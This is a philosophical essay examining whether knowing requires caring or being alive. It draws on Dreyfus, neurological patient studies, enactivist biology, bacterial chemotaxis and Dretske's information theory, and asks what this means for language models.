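The American philosopher Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and kept its main argument through two later editions, the second retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). The programmers he criticised usually gave a machine its knowledge as a list of separate facts, with rules for using them. Dreyfus asked how such a machine could tell which facts are relevant to a given case.

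Somebody who bets on horses normally looks at a horse's age, its past races and its jockey. But the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could add rules about allergies and quarrels. Almost any fact could matter to some race, however, and a machine that checked them all would never place a bet. She could instead make the machine identify the context first and then check only the facts that belong to it. But the machine would then have to know which facts identify the context, so she would still have to solve the problem of which facts are relevant.

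Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation where their needs have made some things stand out before they start to reason. They never begin from a list of neutral facts. When the siren sounds at the poisoned well, the villager thinks of her children and the goats without first running through everything she knows about her village and ruling out irrelevant details such as the colour of the church door.

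Dreyfus thought an engineer could not supply the same thing by writing a goal into the program, because a programmer has to specify a goal in advance, whereas a human need is often vague until something satisfies it. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he then notices different things about the rest of his life. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of the same book, Dreyfus suggested that detached, logical thinking may derive from the involved kind of intelligence that we share with animals, and may need its guidance. As evidence, he pointed out that computers were brilliant at logic but poor at recognising patterns. That evidence no longer holds, because neural networks now recognise faces and speech very well.

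### Caring about getting it right

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, put the complaint more bluntly at the start of his 1979 paper *Understanding Natural Language*, where he said that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Some of his examples need only common sense. If a man left his raincoat in the bathtub because it was wet, a reader who knows what bathtubs are for can tell that "it" means the raincoat. Other examples require a grasp of the whole situation. When boys put away their guns, it matters whether Daddy has just come home during a game of cowboys or the police have just arrived during a robbery.

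Haugeland thought that many stories require still more. To follow a story about a humiliation, readers have to see why it is humiliating, and he held that only a being that cares who it is can see this. By that standard, a machine might interpret the raincoat and guns examples correctly and still be unable to understand a novel.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the point in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguished reckoning from judgment. For Smith, reckoning is calculation with representations, at which computers may far surpass us. Haugeland traced the computational view of thought to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is but reckoning. Judgment, for Smith, is deliberation by someone committed to getting the world itself right. A reckoner may have an excellent model of a well, but a judge also takes the model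 to be about the well and will give it up if the well turns out to be different, because it matters to her which is the case. Smith thought the AI of the time had no judgment, but he did not claim that only living things could ever have it.

Smith's version has an advantage over Dreyfus's, because a commitment to getting things right bears on how a person answers a question. The needs Dreyfus describes explain which questions a person asks, but it is hard to see why the villager's thirst should help her answer them correctly. However, such a commitment is a much more demanding kind of concern than a need. Dogs and toddlers probably lack it, yet they seem to know where the food is.

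### The relevance argument

The argument that Dreyfus and his successors made against machines comes to this:

1. To understand a situation, one has to be able to tell what in it is relevant.
2. What counts as relevant depends on what matters to the one who is judging.
3. Nothing matters to a machine.
4. So a machine does not understand any situation.

The first step is hard to deny if understanding includes explaining things and handling new cases. The third gets some support from Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, even though their book *The Emergent Mind* argues that human thought and the abilities of language models both arise from many simple units that affect one another. They also write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", as Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports. The goals that organise a system's behaviour belong largely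 to the people who choose its training data and rewards. But a system might care about a goal that somebody else gave it, as a child may come to care about her parents' religion, so this does not fully establish the third step. Suri also thinks engineers could one day build goal systems into AI.

Language models challenge the second step the most. Computer scientists later collected sentences like Haugeland's raincoat example into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program has to say what a pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that by 2019 several systems built on language models were getting more than 90% of these sentences right. They did not conclude that the systems had common sense, since a program can do well on such a test without it. But most of what people now use language models for also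 involves choosing what is relevant, and a model told about the poisoned well does not bring up the church door.

The way these networks work also explains why Dreyfus's regress does not stop them. For each word in a text, the network calculates how strongly each earlier word should affect its processing of that word. Training on an enormous amount of writing adjusts the connections that produce these weightings. Nobody lists the relevant facts, and no rule has to identify the context before processing can start. Dreyfus may well have been right that hand-written rules could not determine what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that needs are the only alternative.

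If the second step were true, a model that picks out the relevant facts would have to have concerns of its own, which few defenders of the argument want to say. A simpler conclusion is that relevance depends on what matters to somebody, who need not be the one judging. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) opens with an imaginary woman who is thirsty, tired and unable to see clearly. A program orders tests and confirms that she has type 1 diabetes. Her thirst is relevant because her life is at risk, but the program can use it as a clue without being thirsty or alive, much as a vet can use a cow's symptoms without sharing them.

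### What a defender can still say

A defender may answer that the model got its sense of relevance from people. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart anticipated this reply in 1988, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They accepted that a trainer could teach a neural network humanlike associations, but thought the network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions to form such associations from its own experience. Language models learn from people to whom things mattered, so their ability to pick out what matters comes, in a sense, from ours.

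That seems right as history. But people also get much of their sense of relevance from others, and a medical student who learns from her teachers which symptoms to worry about can then recognise them herself. The reply would be stronger if models failed wherever the human record offered no guidance. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for a weakness of this kind by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis for three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by as much as 65%, though the strongest model tested lost far less. Those models are now several generations old, and children make the same mistake. Still, the experiment shows that one could test the claim about borrowed relevance with cases in which familiar patterns of wording suggest the wrong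 answer.

The defender may also concede that models can judge what is relevant to us, but insist that nothing is relevant to them. The word "understanding" may then be reserved for beings with something at stake. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), the British philosopher Sloman dismissed disputes over whether machines "really" understand as a matter of definition, though he thought an ethical question would remain.

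Smith's version is easier to defend, because a commitment to getting things right should show in behavior. A person who cares whether the well is safe will notice that she has no test result and get one. The model that made up a parcel's arrival time did neither. But engineers can train a system to check its sources and admit ignorance. If it did so reliably and the defender still denied that it understood, he would need to explain what caring adds besides the checking.

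### People who stop acting unless prompted

If understanding depends on concern, people who lose their concern should lose their understanding too. Some neurological patients provide an approximate test of this. Most have damage to the basal ganglia, groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions.

Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe patients whose spontaneous mental activity has largely stopped. When nobody stimulates them, they typically feel that their mind is empty. External stimulation can completely reverse the deficit and restore normal patterns of response. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, such patients may sit silently in one place all day, and their emotional reactions are weak and brief.

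Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one such patient for three years. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, had survived a heroin overdose and 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he did not speak or start any activity unless prompted. He did not complain of his condition, but when asked he acknowledged that he was ill and had trouble with his voice, language and memory. He also said he felt complete mental emptiness and had no emotions. So he knew several things about himself but did nothing with that knowledge until someone asked.

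The researchers tested him at 4, 15 and 36 months. His lack of initiative was so severe at first that they could complete only part of the tests. These are some of the later results:

| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without hints | 39 | 15 | 13 |
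| Words recalled with and without hints | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |

LD's memory scores at 15 months are a weaker illustration of knowledge without drive than they first appear. He remembered few words unaided, but with hints he came fairly close to the typical score, so most of the words were still in his memory. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He went shopping, chose films to watch and had dreams again, yet he recalled no more words without hints than before. Something other than missing drive must have been limiting his recall, probably the damage to his planning and mental control, which remained.

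His score on the visual puzzles is better evidence. In Raven's matrices, a person sees a pattern with a piece missing and must choose the piece that completes it from several options. The puzzles are new to the test-taker, and solving them takes some sense of which features are relevant. LD scored 99, almost exactly average, while his drive was still badly impaired. The examiner did supply the purpose, as a defender can point out, but a purpose supplied by someone else was enough for him to solve the puzzles.

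LD is only one man, and his brain damage was widespread. Riveros and colleagues say that very few reported patients show a clear separation between motivation and cognition. They mention one with damage low in the basal ganglia who had only the behavioural disorder. Another, after a methadone overdose, had intact cognition along with guilt, hopelessness and low energy, which suggests that a good deal still mattered to this patient. Motivation and cognition are often impaired together. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost self-activation and also confabulated, which means producing false memories without intending to deceive anyone.

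It is also unclear how much concern these patients lose. Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour and distinguish emotional, cognitive and auto-activation forms. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* explains that, on their account, a person with the auto-activation form can still process the emotional side of a situation, but the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it fails. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, people with a related condition, adynamia, often know what they want and talk about their plans but cannot get started. If LD had this kind of trouble, things may still have mattered to him in some way, whatever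 he said about his emotions. His case would then count against the drive requirement but hardly against the concern requirement.

Loss of initiative probably does limit what people go on to learn. In *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes explored a room less, even though researchers had stocked it with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. But this concerns how people acquire knowledge, and someone who never opens a cupboard could still learn from a nurse what is in it.

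### The Iowa gambling task

Other patients keep their initiative but seem to lose the feelings that normally guide a choice. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long argued that people who lose access to signals from their bodies make bad decisions, as Eagleman (2026) recalls in *'I feel, therefore I am'*, a review of Damasio's latest book. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with a card game in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997).

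Each player had $2,000 in play money and drew 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks paid $100, but some also carried heavy losses, so ten cards lost the player $250 overall. The other two decks paid only $50 a card but had smaller losses, so ten cards earned $250 overall. The players knew none of this beforehand. From the twentieth card on, the experimenters regularly stopped the game to ask what the players thought was going on. They also measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice.

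Ten healthy people and six patients with damage on both sides of the lower middle part of the frontal lobes played the game. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before reaching for one, while they still could not say what was wrong with those decks. Seven of the ten eventually explained the game correctly, and the other three still chose well. The patients never sweated before reaching for a bad deck. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad and said so, but kept choosing them.

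Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that unconscious bodily signals guide players before they know which decks are better. They thought the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. When they asked healthy players more precise questions, those who chose well could nearly always report which decks were better. The players' knowledge could therefore explain their choices without unconscious bodily signals.

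They also doubted that missing bodily signals explained the patients' choices. The bad decks pay well at first and lose later, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, and patients with similar damage then played normally. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their theory had never required the signals to be unconscious, and that patients who understood the game but still played badly were central to their case.

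Neither criticism undermines the relevant evidence here, which comes from those three patients. They could tell good decks from bad ones without the warning signal, so knowing which decks were bad did not require it. But three people are very few, and presumably they wanted to win. They could say which decks were bad but did not act accordingly. This is a little awkward for functionalists, who hold that a state counts as the belief that a deck is bad partly because it leads someone who wants money to avoid that deck. A functionalist would probably say that the patients had part of the belief, or had it in a damaged form.

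### Pain asymbolia

Pain asymbolia, a rarer condition, comes closer to a loss of concern itself. People with it can feel pain, and say so, but do not seem to mind. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928. When they pricked one patient's palm, she said that it hurt, laughed, and held her hand out further. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for Pain*, studied six people who could tell sharp from dull but reacted to painful stimuli with no emotion or the wrong one. All six had damage to the insula, a fold of the cortex that receives signals from inside the body. Whether that damage causes the condition is open to dispute, because Feinstein and colleagues (2016) later tested a man who had lost nearly all of his insula on both sides and still found pain unpleasant.

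Philosophers disagree about what the patients have lost. Nikola Grahek held in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that their pain has lost its unpleasantness and become a bare sensation. Colin Klein, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), thinks their pains are ordinary but the patients no longer care about their own bodies. He points out that they may also fail to flinch when somebody threatens them, which a change in pain alone would not explain.

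If Klein is right, these patients come closest to a direct test, though only for one object of concern. Schilder and Stengel's patient knew that the pin hurt and where it had gone in, but the six people in the later study did not learn to protect themselves from painful stimuli. Someone who can say that a flame burns and still leaves her hand over it knows the fact, but she doesn't seem to fully understand what is bad about it. That fits the weaker claim suggested by Schopenhauer's bodiless cherub, that a mind without wants would miss what suffering is. It gives no reason to think that the patients understood unrelated subjects, such as geography, any less well. They also still cared about some things, since they talked with their doctors and cooperated with the tests.

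### Does past concern count?

These cases are good evidence that a person can still know a great deal after losing much of the drive to use it. LD could even solve problems he had not seen before. The cases count against the view that each piece of knowledge requires a present drive or feeling.

A defender can retreat to the claim that a knower must have cared at some time. All of these people grew up hungry, curious and afraid, and they learned to speak and play cards while things still mattered to them. On this view, their knowledge is like the charge left in a lamp's battery after it is unplugged. But the lamp would work just as well if its charge had come from a different source, which is a weakness in the defender's claim. The defender could use a teleological theory to explain why the past should count, but such a theory can also count a machine's training.

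No patient could settle this, because a child born without any drives or concerns would not feed and, without constant care, would not live long enough to be tested. Machines are the only available candidates for minds that may never have cared about anything, but whether they know anything is the point in dispute. The patients also differ from machines in having living bodies. LD's heart kept beating and his body kept its temperature while he sat and did nothing. Those who think concern begins with a living body keeping itself alive will say that something was still at stake for him, even when he reported that his mind was empty.

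## Must a knower be alive?

The idea behind the life requirement is that having to stay alive is enough to give a creature something to lose. If so, things continued to matter to LD, whatever he felt, and nothing has ever mattered to a computer. The modern argument for the requirement begins with Hans Jonas, a pupil of Heidegger's, whose book *The Phenomenon of Life* came out in 1966.

### Jonas on staying alive

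A stone goes on existing by keeping the matter it has, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter. In *Why organisms are more than machines*, the physicist Adam Frank explains Jonas's point by noting that the atoms in a person's body today are not the ones that will be there in a year. The pattern they form lasts only while the organism keeps taking in food and getting rid of waste. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The organism is free because it is an individual, separate from its surroundings and not tied to particular atoms, but it is needful because it must keep getting new ones.

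A mouse has to act to keep existing, and it can fail. Some things around it therefore help it, such as grain, and others harm it, such as cats. Rain wears limestone down but doesn't harm it in this sense, because limestone does nothing to stay whole. Jonas thought that purpose came into the world with life, and that the simplest creatures' only purpose is to stay alive.

Some founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had said that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose because it corrects its own course. In another chapter, Jonas answered that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it but has none of its own, because it needs nothing.

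Jonas's best-known sentence, "Life can be known only by life", is about what it takes to know life, though it is easily mistaken for the claim that every knower must be alive. It comes from a thought experiment about a god who knows the position and velocity of every particle and can calculate the whole future. Jonas thinks this god could not tell a living body from a fresh corpse, because being alive is an activity that no momentary arrangement of atoms contains. One may doubt this, since a god who compared successive moments would surely notice that some clumps of matter keep their form while their atoms come and go. It might still miss any feeling the clumps have, and Jonas believed that even bacteria have some. But even if the god cannot recognise life, it can predict every eclipse. It has no metabolism, so if the story makes sense, Jonas has described a knower that is not alive in his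 own sense.

### From self-production to sense-making

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what living things do. They introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for the process by which a living system continually produces its own parts and boundary. For example, reactions inside a cell make its membrane, which keeps together the molecules the reactions need. A car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

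Maturana and Varela at first denied that a self-producing system has any purpose. They called living a kind of cognition, but meant little more than that a cell interacts with its surroundings in ways that let it keep producing itself. Varela later extended the account from self-production to meaning. His example was sucrose, which is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium's metabolism uses it. A chemist who examined only the sucrose could not tell that it was food. In 2002 Varela and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives organisms purposes of their own. In *Life and mind* (2004), a talk in tribute to Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson traced the links between Varela's biology and his later work on experience.

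Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this step. Autopoiesis, or self-production, is all-or-nothing. It separates life from death but not better from worse within a life, so it can't account for illness or fatigue. By this standard, a bacterium in weak sugar water is doing as well as one in strong sugar water, and neither has a reason to move. Di Paolo therefore added a second condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether its state is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to reverse the drift. For example, an adaptive cell swims away when its energy is low, before it starves. A cell that carries on as usual until it falls apart is autopoietic but not adaptive.

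Thompson (2007), in *Mind in life*, brought these ideas together in a long book on biology and the philosophy of experience. Enactivists call the activity that results "sense-making": a living being regulates itself and its dealings with the world by what is good or bad for it, and so its surroundings mean something to it. One can build the life requirement out of this as follows:

1. A living thing continually produces itself, and ceases to exist if it stops.
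2. So some conditions are good for it and others bad, whoever is or isn't watching.
3. If it can regulate itself accordingly, its surroundings have meaning for it.
4. Knowing and understanding are developed forms of having such meaning.
5. Nothing but a living thing has an existence of this kind to maintain.
6. So nothing but a living thing knows or understands.

The first three steps support Thompson's thesis that life and mind are continuous, so that even the simplest organism has something of what makes a mind. But a defender of the life requirement has to show the converse, that there is no mind without life. This doesn't follow from the thesis, just as the fact that every flame gives light doesn't mean that only flames do. Steps 4 and 5 add the restriction to living things. Thompson has since denied, in a letter with Mariel Goddu and Alva Noë, that language models know anything. Step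 5 depends partly on whether engineers can build something that really maintains itself. Step 4 is the philosophical one, and the bacterium is a good test of how far it holds.

### The bacterium and the useless sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims with rotating filaments called flagella. It runs in a fairly straight line when they turn anticlockwise, and tumbles to face a random direction when they turn clockwise. The cell compares the current concentration of a chemical such as sugar with the level a moment ago. If the level is rising, it keeps running; otherwise it tumbles and tries again. Each cell's path looks random, but a population ends up where the sugar is.

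Varela's description fits this well so far, but in 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler made it harder to accept. Adler had collected mutant strains of *E. coli* while studying how it handles the sugar galactose, and he used mutants of this kind to show that the bacterium finds chemicals with a dedicated sensory system (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2025). Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) list his findings in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. Some chemicals that the bacteria consume in quantity don't attract them, while others attract them even though they cannot metabolise them. The bacteria pursue an attractant even when they already have something else to live on. Some mutants can digest a chemical but no longer swim towards it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing it.

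A bacterium may swim towards a molecule that doesn't benefit it, because the molecule fits a receptor on its surface. People are similarly drawn to saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them. If sugar attracts the bacterium by fitting a receptor, it seems unnecessary to add that sugar attracts it because sugar is food.

An enactivist has two different answers. The first is that need shaped the receptors. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* has a receptor that also responds to chemicals the bacterium cannot live on. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports tests of 15 closely related compounds, only one of which the bacterium could grow on. That one bound to the receptor at about a ninth of the concentration that the others needed on average (7.2 against 63 micromolar). The receptor therefore favours what the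 cell can digest, though the signal doesn't depend on digestion. Even an attractant with little food value may be worth following. According to *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, attractants can work like an aroma and lead a colony outward long before its nutrients run out, although they make up only a small part of those nutrients.

This answer connects the receptors to need only through the past selection of ancestors whose receptors served them well. Need then explains only the receptors' origin, unless one adds a theory on which a thing's history fixes what its states mean. The second answer connects them to present need. Egbert and colleagues point out that Adler's result doesn't hold for all bacteria. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolise. If something blocks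 its metabolism of one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant but still responds to others. Even in *E. coli*, the evidence is mixed. Adler reported that glycerol, which the bacterium readily consumes, does not attract it, but a later group saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations.

Egbert and colleagues simulated a cell with no sensors to find out how little such behaviour requires. Its metabolism is one catalyst, which uses energy and raw material to make more of itself and breaks down over time. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble, so a well-fed cell tumbles on the spot and a hungry one wanders off. When the researchers put 100 of these cells on a grid, the cells gathered round the food. When a second food was available everywhere, they stayed where they were. When a toxin blocked the digestion of one food, they left it but still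 gathered round the other. They also moved away from toxins they could not detect, because the toxins slowed their metabolism. Egbert and colleagues note that such a cell can respond suitably to a chemical that neither it nor any ancestor has met, which is hard to imagine with receptors alone.

They call the model a proof of concept. They set its reaction rates by hand to show the behaviour they were interested in, and they left out the energy used in swimming. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, later compared simulated cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their metabolism. Each kind failed to prolong its survival in some situations, but a simple switch was enough to combine the two ways of responding.

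The model does support Varela's description for some bacteria, in which a chemical's effect on the metabolism controls where the cell goes. It is less helpful for step 4, because the simulated cells did everything described above, and nobody thinks that they were alive or that sugar meant anything to them. So an enactivist has to say that only a real cell's decay counts, and that a number falling in a computer's memory is not decay. That may be right, but then the behaviour can't be the evidence for it. In both the real and the simulated cell, the "evaluation" of the surroundings amounts to the level of a substance changing how often a motor reverses, a mechanism hardly more complex than the chemical sensor in the poisoned well.

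### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) tried to show that being alive affects what a system can do. If they were right, the argument would no longer depend on whether one calls a bacterium's behaviour sense-making. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer a creature, for good or ill. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

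Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all the uses of an engine block in advance, and that no use follows logically from another. Besides driving a car, the block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Knowing that it holds paper down doesn't tell anyone that its corners will open a coconut. A planning program can find that use only if somebody has supplied the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They conclude that an algorithm, meaning any process that a standard computer can run, is confined to the kinds of things and properties that its makers defined and the combinations these allow. A person with a leaking ceiling isn't so confined, and may plug the hole with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.

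They say this limit exists because "algorithms cannot want anything". On their account, a system can have a goal only if it has needs, and it can have needs only if it produces and maintains itself. Crows and chimpanzees improvise with tools, and the authors think that bacteria must be able to do so to some small degree.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that a program can't get beyond what its makers defined. This is true of hand-written programs like those Dreyfus criticised, but nobody types a list of facts into a language model. Its makers fix an alphabet of word pieces and some arithmetic, and a fixed alphabet can still express new ideas. Alexander Fleming described penicillin in the same 26 letters as everyone before him. Nobody can list in advance all the novels that people will write in English, but each will be a string of letters, and a machine could print it without having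 the full list.

Roli and colleagues can reply that rearranging symbols never reveals a new property of a physical thing. But a program connected to the world can find such a property by testing physical things. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that varied electronic circuits at random and kept the ones that came closest to producing a regular oscillation. One successful circuit did not oscillate by itself. It had become a radio, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up a signal from nearby computers. The program had no desires and had not been given the information that a circuit board could be an aerial, yet what it did looks very much like finding a new use for an object.

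Roli and colleagues apply their conclusions to robots as well, so they would have to explain why such cases don't count against them. They could say that Bird and Layzell supplied the goal and noticed that the result was a radio. That is true, but it changes the claim from one about what a program can find to one about whose purposes the program serves.

The argument may also prove too much. A crow's brain is a physical object. If a computer could in principle simulate its chemistry closely enough, the simulated crow would improvise as well as the real one, and it would do so by following an algorithm. Roli and colleagues must therefore deny that such a simulation is possible, even in principle. That is a large claim about physics, which the engine block example cannot establish.

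Roli and colleagues wrote that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter makes the cruder objection that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its trained connection strengths. The commenter is right about the claim as written, since two models with different training answer the same question differently. But the objection doesn't address the point that a model, unlike a cell, didn't produce its own parts.

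Later versions of the argument rely more on that point. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while the goals of algorithms come from outside. The notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), describe the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace the underlying idea, a system whose processes sustain one another, from logic to the theory of mind. The newer version is more cautious and harder to refute with a clever circuit, but it also shows less about knowledge. A pharmacologist may understand a disease better than anyone even if she works on it only because her employer told her to.

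### Survival and truth

Suppose the people in one village know their well contains arsenic, while the people in the next village, whose well is also poisoned, believe a demon lives in it. Neither village drinks the water, so both survive. The two beliefs are equally good for survival, but only the first is true. True beliefs can also be deadly. A man who has learned that there is gold at the bottom of a shaft full of bad air may climb down to get it and die, while his neighbour, who wrongly thinks there is none, has no reason to go down.

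Life supplies a standard by which things go well or badly for a creature. The main difficulty for step 4 is that knowledge requires meeting a different standard, that of getting something right.

A defender can answer that true beliefs are more useful in the long run. The second village will be in trouble when a priest announces that he has driven the demon out. This explains well why evolution favoured creatures that mostly get things right. But the belief in the demon was false before the priest came, and would still be false if it kept the village safe for ever, because there was no demon.

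Survival also doesn't always favour accuracy. Suppose one in every hundred rustles in the grass comes from a predator. An animal that stays put when there is a predator loses 1,000 units of whatever it needs to survive, while running away uses 1 unit. Staying put loses 10 units on average, so the animal does best to run every time, even though 99 in 100 of its alarms are false. A person could run while thinking that the rustle was probably the wind, and so act cautiously without believing anything false. A bacterium doesn't have this separation between what it takes to be true and what it does. When it swims towards a sugar that it can't use, it could be described as wrongly registering food or as correctly registering a molecule of a certain shape. The swim was useless given the bacterium's needs, but those needs don't determine which fact about the world, if any, it got wrong.

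Barrett, a sympathetic reader of the enactivists, thinks that adaptivity and agency clarify how self-making leads to sense-making, but that enactivists still need to explain what value is. Barrett asks whether they have found real purposes in nature or only a more sophisticated way to explain why nature appears to have them. Barrett also asks whether a purely "proscriptive" norm, which only rules things out, is enough. "Don't die" is such a norm, and many different beliefs comply with it.

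Biological need explains error least well in subjects that have little to do with staying alive. A herder who thinks that seven goats and five goats make eleven may go hungry, but someone who thinks there is a largest prime number would live as long as someone who knows Euclid's proof that there isn't one. A biological need, such as a bacterium's need for sugar, does not explain what is wrong with that belief.

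### What other people add

Enactivists don't claim that biological need alone explains why an answer in arithmetic is right or wrong. Stapleton and Froese describe enactivism as a single research programme that covers life, mind and social life, and social life is supposed to explain arithmetic. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argued in 2007 that people also make sense of things together. A conversation can go well or badly in ways that neither speaker controls, and it can go badly without threatening either speaker's survival. Children grow up among such activities, and learn to count, promise and give reasons by having others correct them. On this view, a pupil who says that seven and five make eleven has broken a rule that her class maintains, even if nothing she needs depends on the sum.

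This reply goes with a wider notion of what a creature maintains. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, say that the important work in their tradition has extended the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departed from it. Their central idea is now autonomy, which they no longer tie to a cell making its own parts. On this broader view, a habit or a way of life can also need upkeep and break down. A mathematician has to maintain her life as a mathematician as well as her body, and a bad proof threatens that life.

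A shared practice of asking, answering and checking explains arithmetic much better than metabolism does. Because a whole class can agree on a wrong sum, the practice has to include checks that can prove everyone wrong. This account also weakens the case that a knower must be alive. If people get the standard of truth from this practice, life explains only how there came to be anyone to take part. Being alive would be a condition of knowledge only if nothing nonliving could take part, and the argument from the bacterium doesn't show that.

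Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who also call themselves enactivists, accept the gap and build their theory around it. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that basic minds have no content. Content, in their sense, is what can be true or false, as the sentence "the well is poisoned" can. A tree's rings vary with its age, but Hutto and Myin think that no amount of such variation adds up to a claim about its age. Evolution can fit a basic mind to respond to some things in its surroundings and not others without that mind taking the world to be one way or another. Content arrives only with language and similar public practices. They labelled the tradition of Varela and Thompson "autopoietic enactivism", a label that Di Paolo and Thompson consider potentially misleading.

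On Hutto and Myin's view, the bacterium made no claim, so it got no fact wrong when it swam towards the useless sugar and none right when it swam towards the useful one. Its behaviour is therefore not a simple case of knowing that something is so. The view is hard to accept when applied to animals, since a dog that goes straight to where it buried a bone seems to have got something right about the bone's location. Hutto and Myin can reply that the dog has a skill, and that only someone who can talk knows a fact about the bone.

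Hutto and Myin's view also changes what someone would have to show to deny that a language model knows anything. Models produce enormous amounts of talk, and people constantly ask them for reasons and correct them. Someone who accepts the view would have to argue that a model produces the talk without taking part in the practice, perhaps because it has no stake in the answer or no way to check it against the world. Those reasons appeal to the concern requirement and the body requirement, neither of which includes being alive.

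## Can knowledge be explained without biological need?

Having to survive gives a creature something to lose, but that does not explain what is wrong with a false belief about prime numbers. A theory of knowledge that leaves out biological need must also explain error to be an improvement. One of the most detailed attempts is *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, which explains knowledge in terms of information and starts with an idea from engineering.

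### From bits to knowledge

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a measure of how much information a source produces. It depends only on how probable the possible messages are. For a fuel gauge that can show eight equally likely levels, the sum is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = 8 × (1/8 × 3) = 3 bits

Singling out one of eight equally likely levels takes three yes-or-no questions, so a petrol gauge with eight such levels gives 3 bits of information. A sensor that measures toxin in a well also gives 3 bits if it has eight equally likely readings. Shannon deliberately left out what a message is about, because an engineer who designs a telephone line doesn't need to know.

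Dretske defined knowledge in terms of the information a signal carries. Let *s* be a thing, such as a tank, and F a property it may have, such as being empty. A signal carries the information that *s* is F when the probability that *s* is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. A person knows that *s* is F when this information causes or sustains her belief that *s* is F.

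A receiver's background knowledge affects what they learn from a signal. In one of Dretske's examples, a peanut lies under one of four shells. Someone who has already seen that two of them are empty learns where the peanut is when a third turns out to be empty. A newcomer who sees only the third shell learns only that the peanut isn't there. The definition also explains why Dharmottara's travellers, who saw a mirage and happened to find water under a rock, had a true belief but not knowledge. The shimmer would have looked the same if the ground had been dry, so it carried no information about water.

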